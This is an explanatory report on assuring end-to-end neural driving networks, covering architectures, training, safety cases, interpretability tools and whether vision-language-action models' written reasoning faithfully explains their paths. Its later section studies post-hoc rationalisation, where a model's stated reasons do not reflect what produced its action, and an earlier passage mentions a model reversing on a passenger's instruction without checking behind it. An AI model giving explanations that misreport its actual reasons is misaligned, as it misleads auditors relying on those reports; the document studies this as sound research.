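# Assuring End-to-End Neural Networks in Autonomous Vehicles: Interpretability, Robustness, Rare Inputs and Causal Guarantees

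## What is an end-to-end driving network, and what must an assurance argument show?

An end-to-end driving network is a machine-learning model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or a steering and speed command. In 1989, a three-layer neural network named ALVINN steered a test vehicle along roads. Kapse (2026) recounts in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that ALVINN used 29 hidden units to compute a turn curvature from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser image. The industry has mostly built its driving software from separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, but is now moving toward end-to-end networks. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace this shift through Tesla's Full Self-Driving, Rivian's and NVIDIA's platforms and the commercial robotaxis, and report that several manufacturers plan to sell end-to-end driving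 under human supervision from 2026 onwards.

The term "end-to-end" has broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that its narrowest sense covers only networks that go straight from sensor data to controls. They use a wider definition, under which a system is end-to-end if its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or motion plan, whatever its internal structure. Training can then use calculus to trace an error in the final path back to every adjustable number in the model, and it changes all of those numbers together. A network that also outputs detected cars and pedestrians can therefore still be end-to-end. The label matters little when arguing that the car is safe, because that argument depends on which quantities an engineer can access.

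### One pedestrian, four designs

Take a car that drives at 40 km/h past a line of parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps into the road from behind a van.

A modular system consists of separately specified parts that pass defined quantities to each other. Once enough of a person's body is visible, the perception part outputs a box around them with a class ("pedestrian"), position, speed and confidence score. The prediction part uses the box to produce a few likely future paths, each with a probability. The planner picks a path that includes braking, and the controller converts that path into brake pressure. Engineers can log each of these outputs, and after a near miss they might find that the box appeared 0.4 seconds late but the later parts worked correctly. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, add that fixed interfaces let developers assure each part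 separately and update one without assuring the whole system again, as long as each part meets its specification.

The drawback is that a box holds only the kinds of information its designers included. The pedestrian's feet may show under the van a second before the body does, but if the interface has no field for this, the planner never gets that information. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the problem with two scenes in which the map of free space looks much the same but the right speed is very different. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other is a street outside a school, with a bus waiting on one side and children about to cross between parked vehicles on the other.

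A monolithic network takes in camera frames and outputs only a path or a steering and braking command. Its latent features, the numbers that carry information from layer to layer, have no assigned meaning. If the car brakes late for the pedestrian, the log shows the late braking but not why it happened. The features may have failed to distinguish the person from the van, or they may have distinguished them and the later layers still produced a path at full speed.

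A multi-head network keeps the shared latent features and adds further outputs, or heads. UniAD, a research design that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, organises detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy and planning around the final plan. In the street scene, an engineer could read off a detected pedestrian, a forecast of where the person will walk and the planned path, much as in the modular system. These outputs are weaker evidence of how the plan was produced, because the modular planner receives only the box about the person, whereas the planning head of a multi-head network may use latent features that never pass through the box. A correct box and a correct braking path therefore don't establish that the braking depended on the box.

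Some variants fall in between. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces DrivoR, which compresses the camera images into a small set of tokens, generates several candidate paths from them and scores each candidate, with readable sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. An engineer could look at the rejected paths as well as the chosen one.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a driving model built on a vision-language model, so it can write text as well as produce a path. For the pedestrian, it might output a braking path and a sentence such as "slowing for a person behind the van". The sentence is the most readable item in any of the four designs, but it may not give the actual cause of the braking. Many VLAs also accept instructions in ordinary language, which creates a hazard that the other designs lack. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026),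 in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, give the example of a car that reverses on a passenger's instruction without adequately checking what is behind it.

### Why developers give up the readable handovers

Guan and colleagues describe three ways that handovers between modules go wrong in a modular system. Perception modules are optimised for detection scores that are only weakly related to driving well. Prediction modules produce forecasts that the planner can't use. Planners receive delayed or simplified summaries that leave out some of the sensor data. Joint training addresses all three problems because the error in the final path is used to adjust the early layers too. For example, a detection score may count a missed parked car at 80 metres the same as a missed pedestrian at 10 metres, while training on the path gives more weight to errors that change the driving.

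Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, made the argument about lost information in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026). He conceded that modular designs are easier to debug, but said that their performance has a low ceiling and that it is better to let information flow until the last decision. In one example, a car ahead of a Tesla began to lose grip on a slippery road. The Tesla began to slow before the car hit the barrier, while the car was still moving away from the Tesla's path. A rule that brakes for objects on a collision course would not yet have fired. In another example, there is a large puddle with a clear, empty oncoming lane beside it. Most drivers would go round the puddle, and Elluswamy argued that driving consists of thousands of such small value judgments which nobody can write out as code.

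Fewer, larger models also gain more from additional data and computing power. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company describes an earlier practice of using separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and calls the result unmaintainable. Elluswamy argues that fixing one behaviour in a patchwork system breaks another, while a single large model can train on all the difficult cases at once. He also says that Tesla's software drove in China before the company had any Chinese training data.

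The vendor selected the video clips, which show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs. The structural argument is stronger, partly because people with no product to sell make a similar one. Ullrich and colleagues observe that good driving makes perception, prediction and planning depend on one another, because what the car plans to do affects what the pedestrian will do, which in turn affects the plan. Once developers build in these feedback loops, the car may behave badly even when every value that crosses an interface is within its permitted range. This makes the modular system a weaker baseline than it first appears, because its large advantage for assurance shrinks as it gets better at driving.

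### Who uses which design in 2026

Waymo and its rivals appear further apart in their public statements than in their technical documents. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Waymo runs a multi-head network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange latent features and are trained end to end, but that also output objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout in readable form. One component is a vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Waymo's 2026 conference slides also list rationales and text among the outputs, which puts the design partway toward a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A separate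 onboard layer checks the paths the network proposes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes that Waymo trains its model end to end, as Tesla and Wayve do.

In Elluswamy's illustration, Tesla's network reduces roughly two billion input tokens to two output tokens, the next steering value and the next acceleration. Elluswamy also showed outputs for vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, three-dimensional geometry and written reasoning, which engineers use for debugging. Because of these additional outputs, the network is better described as multi-head than monolithic. Elluswamy did not specify in the talk which of them run continuously in customers' cars or how much the steering depends on them.

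Wayve, a British company, is harder to classify because the two accounts below don't disclose which extra outputs its production network has, so it could be monolithic or multi-head. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a Wayve employee, describes the company's AV2.0 system as one neural network that performs all driving tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall accepted the summary "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle" but added that the architecture must also support a safety case. The question has some urgency because a February 2026 announcement on the website of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, promised commercial robotaxi trials with Uber that year and passenger cars from 2027.

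The best account of three other developers' systems is second-hand, from 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report in Japanese on a September 2026 industry summit. NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA with 34 billion parameters that it shrinks to about 2 billion to run in a vehicle beside a conventional driving system. Turing, a Japanese start-up, uses a single model that takes input from seven cameras and outputs path and control, and is working on language as an intermediate representation. Momenta, a Chinese supplier, said its R7 model trains on large amounts of driving data to absorb physical regularities, but did not disclose what type of model it is. A PwC consultant told the summit that hybrids of hand-written rules and end-to-end learning are now the mainstream.

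### How developers train and test these networks

Most of these networks start with imitation learning. Developers record expert drivers, so that each training example pairs an observation $o_i$ (sensor data, speed, route) with the action $a_i$ that the expert took. They then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average mismatch small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

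Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the network's output for that observation and $\ell$ measures its distance from the expert's action. The formula has no term for pedestrians, collisions or traffic laws, which affect training only through what the experts did. Guan and colleagues trace a known weakness of this method through the early research. A small error takes the car into a situation the experts rarely encountered, where the training data contain few examples to learn from, and the errors then compound. ChauffeurNet, an earlier research system, countered this by training on artificially disturbed examples so that the network could learn to recover.

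Reinforcement learning trains the network with a score instead of recorded driving. The developer defines a reward $r_t$ for each moment, positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision, and training raises the expected total $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t r_t\big]$ by letting the network act and learn from the results. This happens mostly in simulation because mistakes on a public road are dangerous. Waymo trains its driver this way, using a simulator and an automated critic. Unlike imitation learning, the reward states part of the intended behaviour explicitly, although a few weighted terms describe good driving incompletely.

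In an open-loop test, developers feed the network a recorded drive and compare its path with the human driver's, usually by measuring the average distance between the two. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but according to Guan and colleagues they often fail to capture collision avoidance, progress along the route, obedience to rules, comfort, and recovery from the network's own mistakes. For example, a path half a metre closer to a pedestrian than the human driver's receives the same error as one half a metre further away. And if the network brakes too late, the next frame still comes from the recorded car, which braked in time.

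In a closed-loop test, whether on a test track, on the road or in a simulator, the network's actions change what the sensors record next. If the network brakes late, for example, the sensors record the pedestrian at a closer distance. Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop: the car responds to the network, but the surrounding traffic follows its recorded course regardless. When a test uses a simulator, the strength of the evidence depends partly on how realistic the simulator is. According to Elluswamy, Tesla trains its simulator on the same data set as its driving network. This is efficient, but a situation missing from that data is likely to be missing from both.

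### What an assurance case contains

A test result supports a claim only for stated conditions. For a driving system, those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which it is meant to drive. A crude example is "urban streets up to 50 km/h, by day, no snow".

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, take over an international standard's definition, under which the argument must be open to audit and must make its assumptions explicit. Yu and colleagues built a small one for SimLingo, a research VLA. In outline:

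- **Top claim:** SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
- **Context:** it drives in CARLA, a simulator, in closed loop, with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
- **Assumption:** the model is in its action mode.
- **Sub-claims:** it processes the camera information properly, reaches its destination, accepts safe instructions and rejects dangerous ones. The claims about instructions split further by situation, for instance at an intersection, when overtaking or in reverse.
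- **Evidence:** for each lowest claim, material from the system's documentation and outputs.

The context here does the job of an ODD, and it keeps the claim modest. Nothing in this case applies to a real street.

A sub-claim for the pedestrian and the van might be that "the car does not hit a person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle". At 40 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 12 metres to stop. If the person appears 8 metres ahead and the car has no room to steer, the claim is false however good the network is. One option is to assume that people appear no closer than 12 metres, but real people will violate that assumption. Another is to add a claim that the car slows near parked vans before anyone appears. From 30 km/h, it would stop in about 7.5 metres. Turing is working on this ability to infer what a camera's blind spots might hide.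 The added claim would still need to specify how much the car should slow, beside which vehicles and on what kind of street.

Chen and colleagues show where that question fits in a full-size argument. Their case for Wayve's system starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with one that is easier to test, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. This replacement is valid only if the requirements are complete and correct, which is a separate claim. The argument then branches into requirements, testing and monitoring after release. A complete version would contain at least 150 smaller cases, plus counterarguments that must be answered or accepted as remaining risk. The evidence in their worked examples includes the definition of the ODD, review reports, a quality score for the training data and the CVs of the test staff. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't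 show how the network drives past a van, so the argument depends mainly on the test results and on the claim that the requirements are complete and correct.

The top claim also depends on who bears responsibility. Tesla sells its system as Level 2 automation, which a human driver must supervise at all times. In *Article 39*, its submission for European approval, Tesla argues that safety comes from the system, the driver and the driver monitoring together. For a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel (Level 4), the argument must show that the system is safe without a driver.

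### The semantic gap

The side claim about complete requirements is the hardest to support. Schnitzer and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a system is intended to do and what anyone has specified, and they give two causes. First, a network's parameters are fitted to data in training rather than set directly by developers, and the result is often too complex for people to follow. Second, the operating environment is so varied that how finely to describe it is still an open research question.

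An end-to-end network's training data serve as its specification. For example, the closest thing it has to a requirement about speed beside parked vans is a set of recordings of people driving past them, some carefully and some not. Tesla told European regulators that its network learns to imitate high-quality human driving, and that its way of choosing a path is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

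That statement and Elluswamy's puddle both rest on the fact that good driving is hard to specify. If nobody can write it down as code, it will also be hard to write down as a requirement to test against, so the best argument for end-to-end design is also the main difficulty in assuring it. Engineers can specify some outcomes without specifying how to reach them, such as avoiding collisions, keeping a minimum clearance and not running red lights. These requirements are useful but leave much uncovered, including the right speed on an empty street outside a school. Modular systems also have this gap, because their perception parts learn from data too. But each labelled image for a pedestrian detector comes with a right answer, whereas a recording used to train a driving network shows only one of many acceptable paths.

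Five obstacles stand in the way of closing the gap with evidence:

- The internal representations are unreadable, so an engineer cannot simply look up whether the features behind a path included the pedestrian.
- Training can reward misleading cues, as in Elluswamy's own example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.
- Under domain shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training, good results from the one may not carry over to the other.
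- Rare inputs include many of the situations that matter most, and training and test data hold few or no examples of them.
- The parts of the network exchange latent features, which leaves no usable contracts, meaning stated assumptions and guarantees for each part from which someone could prove the whole safe.

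## Can engineers tell what the network has represented?

When the car brakes late for the pedestrian behind the van, an engineer can record the network's latent features from the moment the person's head came into view. The recording contains a few hundred to a few thousand numbers for each patch of the scene, depending on the network. None of these numbers is labelled "pedestrian", and usually no single one represents a pedestrian on its own.

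### Why a latent feature has no fixed meaning

Training adjusts a network based only on its outputs. An engineer could swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, and the network would produce the same paths, so nothing ties a concept to a particular unit. Instead, a concept tends to correspond to a direction, a pattern of values spread over many units.

Each unit also serves several concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, explain that networks often learn more features than they have dimensions, so the patterns have to overlap. A made-up layer with two units and three concepts shows the effect:

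- pedestrian: (1, 0)
- wet road: (−0.5, 0.87)
- parked van: (−0.5, −0.87)

A reading of −0.5 on the first unit could mean either a wet road or a parked van. If all three concepts are present, their patterns add up to (0, 0), the same reading as for an empty, dry street. Real layers have far more units, and only a few of their concepts are present at any moment, so this interference is usually small.

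An assessor normally traces each requirement to the part of the system that meets it, and then to a test of that part. A neural network has no separate part that meets a requirement such as "detect a person beside a parked vehicle". In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) list the incomprehensibility of networks among fourteen safety concerns. A safety argument has to identify sources of error and show what the developer did about them. They write that an unreadable network limits that argument and leaves mostly statistical tests of a black box. They were writing about perception networks, which at least output a set of objects or labelled pixels, whereas a monolithic driving network outputs neither.

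Errors are also harder to diagnose when engineers can't tell what the network has represented. The late braking could have happened because the features didn't represent the pedestrian or because later layers ignored that information, and the two faults need different repairs. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the usual response to a driving error as expensive rounds of data collection and retraining, guided largely by guesswork.

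The planner $f$, meaning the network's later layers, turns the latent features $h$ into a path. Information about pedestrians is present in $h$ if some function $g$ recovers it, so that $g(h)$ matches "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" across many scenes. The planner uses that information if changing only that part of $h$ changes the path $f(h)$. Engineers can determine from recordings whether the information is present, but they have to intervene on $h$ to show that the planner uses it.

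### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map colours the camera image according to how strongly each region affects the planned path. The simplest kind computes the gradient of the path with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the path changes per small change in that pixel. An attention map instead shows the weights a layer uses to combine information from different regions.

A gradient gives evidence of which parts of an image the network used, but not of what it represented there. A bright patch over the pedestrian could appear whether the network registered a person, an obstacle or just a vertical edge. Attention weights are weaker evidence of use, since later layers may discard what an earlier layer collected. Motzkus and Bernhard add that a unit may represent lighting or weather, which no patch of the image can show, or may respond to everything except the object. In one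 of their networks, the arithmetic of the image layers also produced a bright centre that could mask the real signal.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the features themselves easier to interpret. They started from TCP, an imitation-learning model with one front camera, and added a term to its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max\big(\hat s^{\,1}_{ij},\,\dots,\,\hat s^{\,n}_{ij}\big)$$

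Here $\hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the share of feature map $l$'s activity at image position $(i,j)$, scaled by how active that map is overall. The sum is small if every map peaks at the same spot. The loss falls when maps peak in different places, so training favours diverse features. The researchers compared the resulting network with their own retrained copy of TCP in the CARLA simulator, first over five runs on validation routes and then on the 100 secret routes of CARLA's public leaderboard.

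| Infractions per km | TCP, validation routes | Diverse features, validation routes | TCP, leaderboard | Diverse features, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop signs | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Collisions with fixed layout | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
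| Car blocked | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

CARLA's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on the validation routes and from 58.6 to 70.7 on the leaderboard. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the worse stop-sign figure to higher speed. Most stop signs on the validation routes are painted on the road, and the simulator counts a stop only if the car slows enough inside a small zone. The original TCP drove very slowly, so it met this condition more often by accident.

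The evidence that the features became more interpretable is weaker than the evidence that the car drove better. In one town, the highlighted region covered 33% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 8%. But only about 2% of the highlighted region lay on those objects both before and after, which suggests that the region mostly grew. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reply that the model also relies on useful features outside the labelled objects. They may be right, but they report no test that changes a feature to see whether the path changes. Their link between interpretability and fewer infractions is a correlation drawn from comparing two trained models.

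### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a network's latent features while keeping the network frozen. A linear probe for the pedestrian would compute $\hat c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to match labelled scenes. High accuracy on new scenes shows that the information is present in an easily readable form. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) cautions that this does not establish that the model uses the information. A low score does not show that the information is absent, because a different kind of probe can sometimes succeed where a simple one fails. For example, engineers could not read some road facts from the late layers of an Audi network, but those layers may still contain them.

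Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, went further by following their probes with interventions. They studied three models: one trained by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning and one built to predict traffic. All three receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images, so the study tests the method but doesn't cover perception. The probes had to predict which cell of an 8-by-8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. To avoid crediting a model with information already obvious in its input, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw input from the score of the probe trained on the model.

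The collision results are the most useful for an assessor. In the imitation model, the probe's signal for the vehicle the model was about to hit was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the collision, and became concentrated only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely to give much data. These results are close to the diagnosis the engineer wanted for the late braking, because they place the problem in what the model anticipated.

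To test whether the models use these predictions, they added the probe's direction $w$ for a chosen future position to the other vehicle's internal features, as if the model had predicted that position. The plan for the model's own car changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for the traffic model. These predictions therefore affect planning, but the plan stayed the same in more than a third of cases. This plan was itself the output of another probe on a later layer, so the experiment does not show that the car would have driven differently.

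Engineers can avoid the gap between what a probe can read and what the planner can use by using the planner itself as the probe. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) does this for a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model. At each of 33 depths, it feeds the token the planner works from into the frozen planner and records the resulting path. The results show the depth at which the representation becomes usable by that planner. They can't show whether the same information was already present earlier in a form that only a separately trained probe could read.

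### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck builds the labels in from the start. The developer forces everything through a layer whose units have assigned meanings, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "light is red", and trains the planner on those values alone:

$$\text{image} \rightarrow c = (c_1,\dots,c_k) \rightarrow \text{path } f(c)$$

A concept bottleneck comes closest to showing both what the network has represented and whether that representation affects the planned path. The concept values are logged, and an engineer can set "pedestrian ahead" to zero and see how the path changes. But these values fully account for the path only if the image can't influence it by another route and each unit encodes only its labelled concept. If the values are continuous, training may encode extra information in their exact size, so that 0.81 and 0.86 both mean "pedestrian" to a reader but lead to different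 speeds.

A bottleneck also has the narrow interface of a modular system, so the planner receives only the concepts that someone chose. The method doesn't help with a network that already exists. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that changes to the architecture require retraining, so they analyse models that are already trained.

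### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap between concepts. It learns a dictionary $D$ of directions, often more of them than the layer has units, and describes each set of latent features $x$ as a sum of only a few:

$$x \approx Dz, \qquad z \text{ has at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

Training minimises the error $\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2$. In the two-unit example, a good dictionary would contain the three directions for pedestrian, wet road and van. Engineers don't specify the concepts in advance, but name each entry after training, mainly by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

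Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. Several dictionary entries responded to a car ahead, with different entries for different distances, types or colours of car. In one scene, an entry for yellow markings at left turns was highly active while the autonomous car went straight, and it counted against the chosen path. They conclude that the prediction does not necessarily depend on every active entry.

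Their interventions produced two findings that an assessor could use. Removing iPad's rear camera from the input did not change the dictionary entries, and they found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. In GTRS, an entry for "car ahead" influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because close, slow cars often appear at traffic lights and the network has learned that correlation instead of the light itself.

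Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three entries in GTRS, which raised its overall benchmark score from 0.496 to 0.593. The car became more cautious, as its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972 and its score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. They chose these entries for their effect on the scoring heads, not for the concepts they represented. Engineers can therefore show that the planner uses a feature without knowing what the feature means, which is the reverse of the problem with probes.

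Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested both what each dictionary entry responds to and how it affects braking. They edited images from the planner's single camera to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which entries responded. Separately, they amplified each entry and measured the change in braking. If the entries that respond to a red light also make the car brake, the two measurements should agree. They agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with about half by chance, and their correlation was 0.172, which means that one measurement accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. All tests were open-loop.

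The same study reports that groups of entries recovered the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the intended route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. Across controlled combinations, the image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the entries directly and 18.5% through its interaction with route and past motion. Route and past motion alone accounted for the other two-thirds.

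A dictionary can also be accurate without being meaningful. Tao and colleagues compared seven dictionary methods on three driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop and also produce actions. One method reconstructed the latent features less accurately than the plain sparse autoencoder but matched human labels better. Even the best method averaged an F1 score of only about 0.35, where 1 is perfect, when it used one entry per concept to locate cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights.

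They also prevented two simulated collisions by adding a direction associated with cars in one scene and removing one associated with roads in the other. They had selected both scenes, and the edits were about 10 and 2.5 times the size of the original activations. Changes that large push a network well outside the states it normally reaches. The result shows that these directions can alter the path, but not that they do so in ordinary driving.

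These methods come from work on language models and are not guaranteed to explain a driving network completely. Motzkus and Bernhard think it is generally infeasible to give every dictionary entry a clear meaning, and they say that fully understanding the concepts and how they interact is a largely open research problem.

### Do the extra outputs reveal the planner's reasons?

A multi-head network seems to need none of these tools, since it already outputs a list of objects. In many designs, however, the list and the path are two separate readings of the same latent features:

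$$\text{objects} = g(h), \qquad \text{path} = f(h)$$

The object head $g$ is then like a probe, except that it was trained with the rest of the network. A correct list of objects shows that $h$ contained the information, but $f$ may have responded to something else in $h$, such as brake lights on the car in front. Similarly, the sentences a VLA writes about its own driving may be correct even if its driving depended on something else.

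*PARA-Drive*, by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, describes an NVIDIA research network whose perception, prediction and planning heads are trained side by side on shared features, with no dependency between them. Heads can be switched off to make the network run faster. If the network can plan with its object head switched off, the object list can't be a cause of the path. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on this design partly because the planner works independently of the extra tasks.

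Other designs do pass the objects to the planner, alongside the shared features. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran an ablation on such a planner, which means that they removed one input at a time and measured the damage. Their model drives in CARLA. Its planner receives shared features that describe the scene from above, plus explicit information about obstacles, traffic lights, the map and the route. They set each input to zero in turn:

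| Input removed | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Shared features | 51.66 |
| Traffic-light states | 49.74 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |

Removing the obstacle list made almost no difference. Removing the high-level route command raised the score slightly, to 96.61, so a half-point change is probably noise. The planner evidently got its obstacle information from the shared features. When Li and colleagues masked parts of those features, the car hit obstacles more often, even though the explicit information was still available.

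The planner could do without the obstacle list even though the list in this experiment came from the simulator and was correct. A real head would supply a less accurate one. The ablation is limited because Li and colleagues randomly hid inputs during training, which teaches a network to cope without any one of them, and because the scores appear to come from routes only 70 metres long. It also tests only whether the planner needs the list, not whether it ever uses it. By a gradient measure, the model became more sensitive to the list when something blocked the road. It may use the list when it is available and rely on the shared features when it isn't.

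The traffic-light result shows that an explicit input can also be essential. An assessor therefore can't assume whether the input is essential for a given head and has to run the ablation on that network. For the pedestrian, the decisive experiment would remove the person from the list but not from the shared features, then do the reverse, and compare the two paths.

### Could good testing make interpretation unnecessary?

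One objection is that engineers don't need to know what the network has represented if the car behaves well, just as examiners license human drivers without inspecting their brains. The claim in the assurance case is about behaviour: the car does not hit a person who steps out from behind a van. The objection has some force, because none of the tools above could establish this claim today, and even with a perfect account of the latent features, engineers would still have to test the braking distance.

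The argument would then have to rest on the tests alone. They would need to represent the whole ODD, give enough weight to rare and severe situations, and check a complete set of requirements. Developers would also have to repeat them after every retraining, since without knowing how the old version worked, they have little basis for applying its results to the new one. Abrecht and colleagues warn that even networks with equally good scores can have completely different faults that nobody has noticed. For example, two networks might stop for every dummy on a test track, one because it detects a human shape and the other because it detects the van that the test team always parks there, and more runs on that track would not reveal the difference.

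Interpretation can still help testers choose their next tests. Given the "car ahead" entry in GTRS, they could stage a red light with no car in front, and a green light with a stopped car ahead. They could also test iPad, which leaves its rear camera unused, in a scenario where the only warning comes from behind.

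## Does the reasoning a driving model writes explain what it does?

Engineers can read what a vision-language-action model (VLA) writes about a manoeuvre without a probe or a dictionary of features. Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, might output a path that shifts slightly to the right and the text "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, describes such text as making driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation".

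An auditor can rely on the sentence only if it is a faithful explanation, meaning it reports what produced the path. Here, the truck would have to be the reason the car moved over. An unfaithful sentence can still be accurate. For example, a pedestrian in the camera image could cause the network to write "slowing for a pedestrian" and also cause it to brake, but through separate routes in the network.

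### How the text could affect the path

A VLA writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the camera images, the car's recent motion, any route instruction and the tokens already written. Designs differ in how the reasoning text can affect the path, even though the path comes last and so looks like the reasoning's conclusion.

After its last word, AutoVLA, a research model, keeps generating tokens in the same way, now from a codebook of short movements. Each choice can draw on the sentences as well as the images. The Alpamayo models use a separate action generator, which refines random noise into a path in small steps. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report, this generator takes as input the language model's stored internal values for the images, the car's motion and the text. ORION, another research model, answers several rounds of questions about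 the scene, but its planner works from a single planning token, a set of latent features, and does not receive the written words.

In all three designs, camera information can influence the path without passing through the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, calls the core risk post-hoc rationalisation, in which the text looks like reasoning but a separate planner or action generator produced the action.

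The way developers make the training text adds to this risk. Nobody recorded what the human drivers were thinking, so an outsider has to explain their decisions. For Alpamayo, whose text NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation", a human annotator or a model such as GPT-5 looks at the two seconds before a decision and lists what could have influenced the driver. The annotator then uses the next six seconds to identify what the driver did, and writes a short explanation linking the two. Limiting the causes to the first two seconds excludes events the driver could not yet have seen, which NVIDIA found in the explanations in older data sets. The model learns its sentences from annotators and its paths from drivers, and NVIDIA acknowledges that this stage of training does not explicitly make the two match.

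### Editing the text and measuring the path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene, edited that text, and had the model generate a path from the edited version. The images, motion history and random seed stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

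- Negation reverses the decision using a fixed template.
- A "mistake" is a language model's rewrite of the decision, such as "nudge left" for "nudge right".
- A swap brings in the decision sentence from another scene.
- Filler replaces the text with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Deletion leaves no text at all.

Any new wording can disturb a network, even if the meaning stays the same. They therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

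$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = D(a_{\text{edit}},\, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path from the model's own text, and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. For scale, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. They used 799 scenes from the public DriveLM data set and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table gives the average shifts in metres.

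| Model and data | Negation | Mistake | Swap | Filler | Deletion | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
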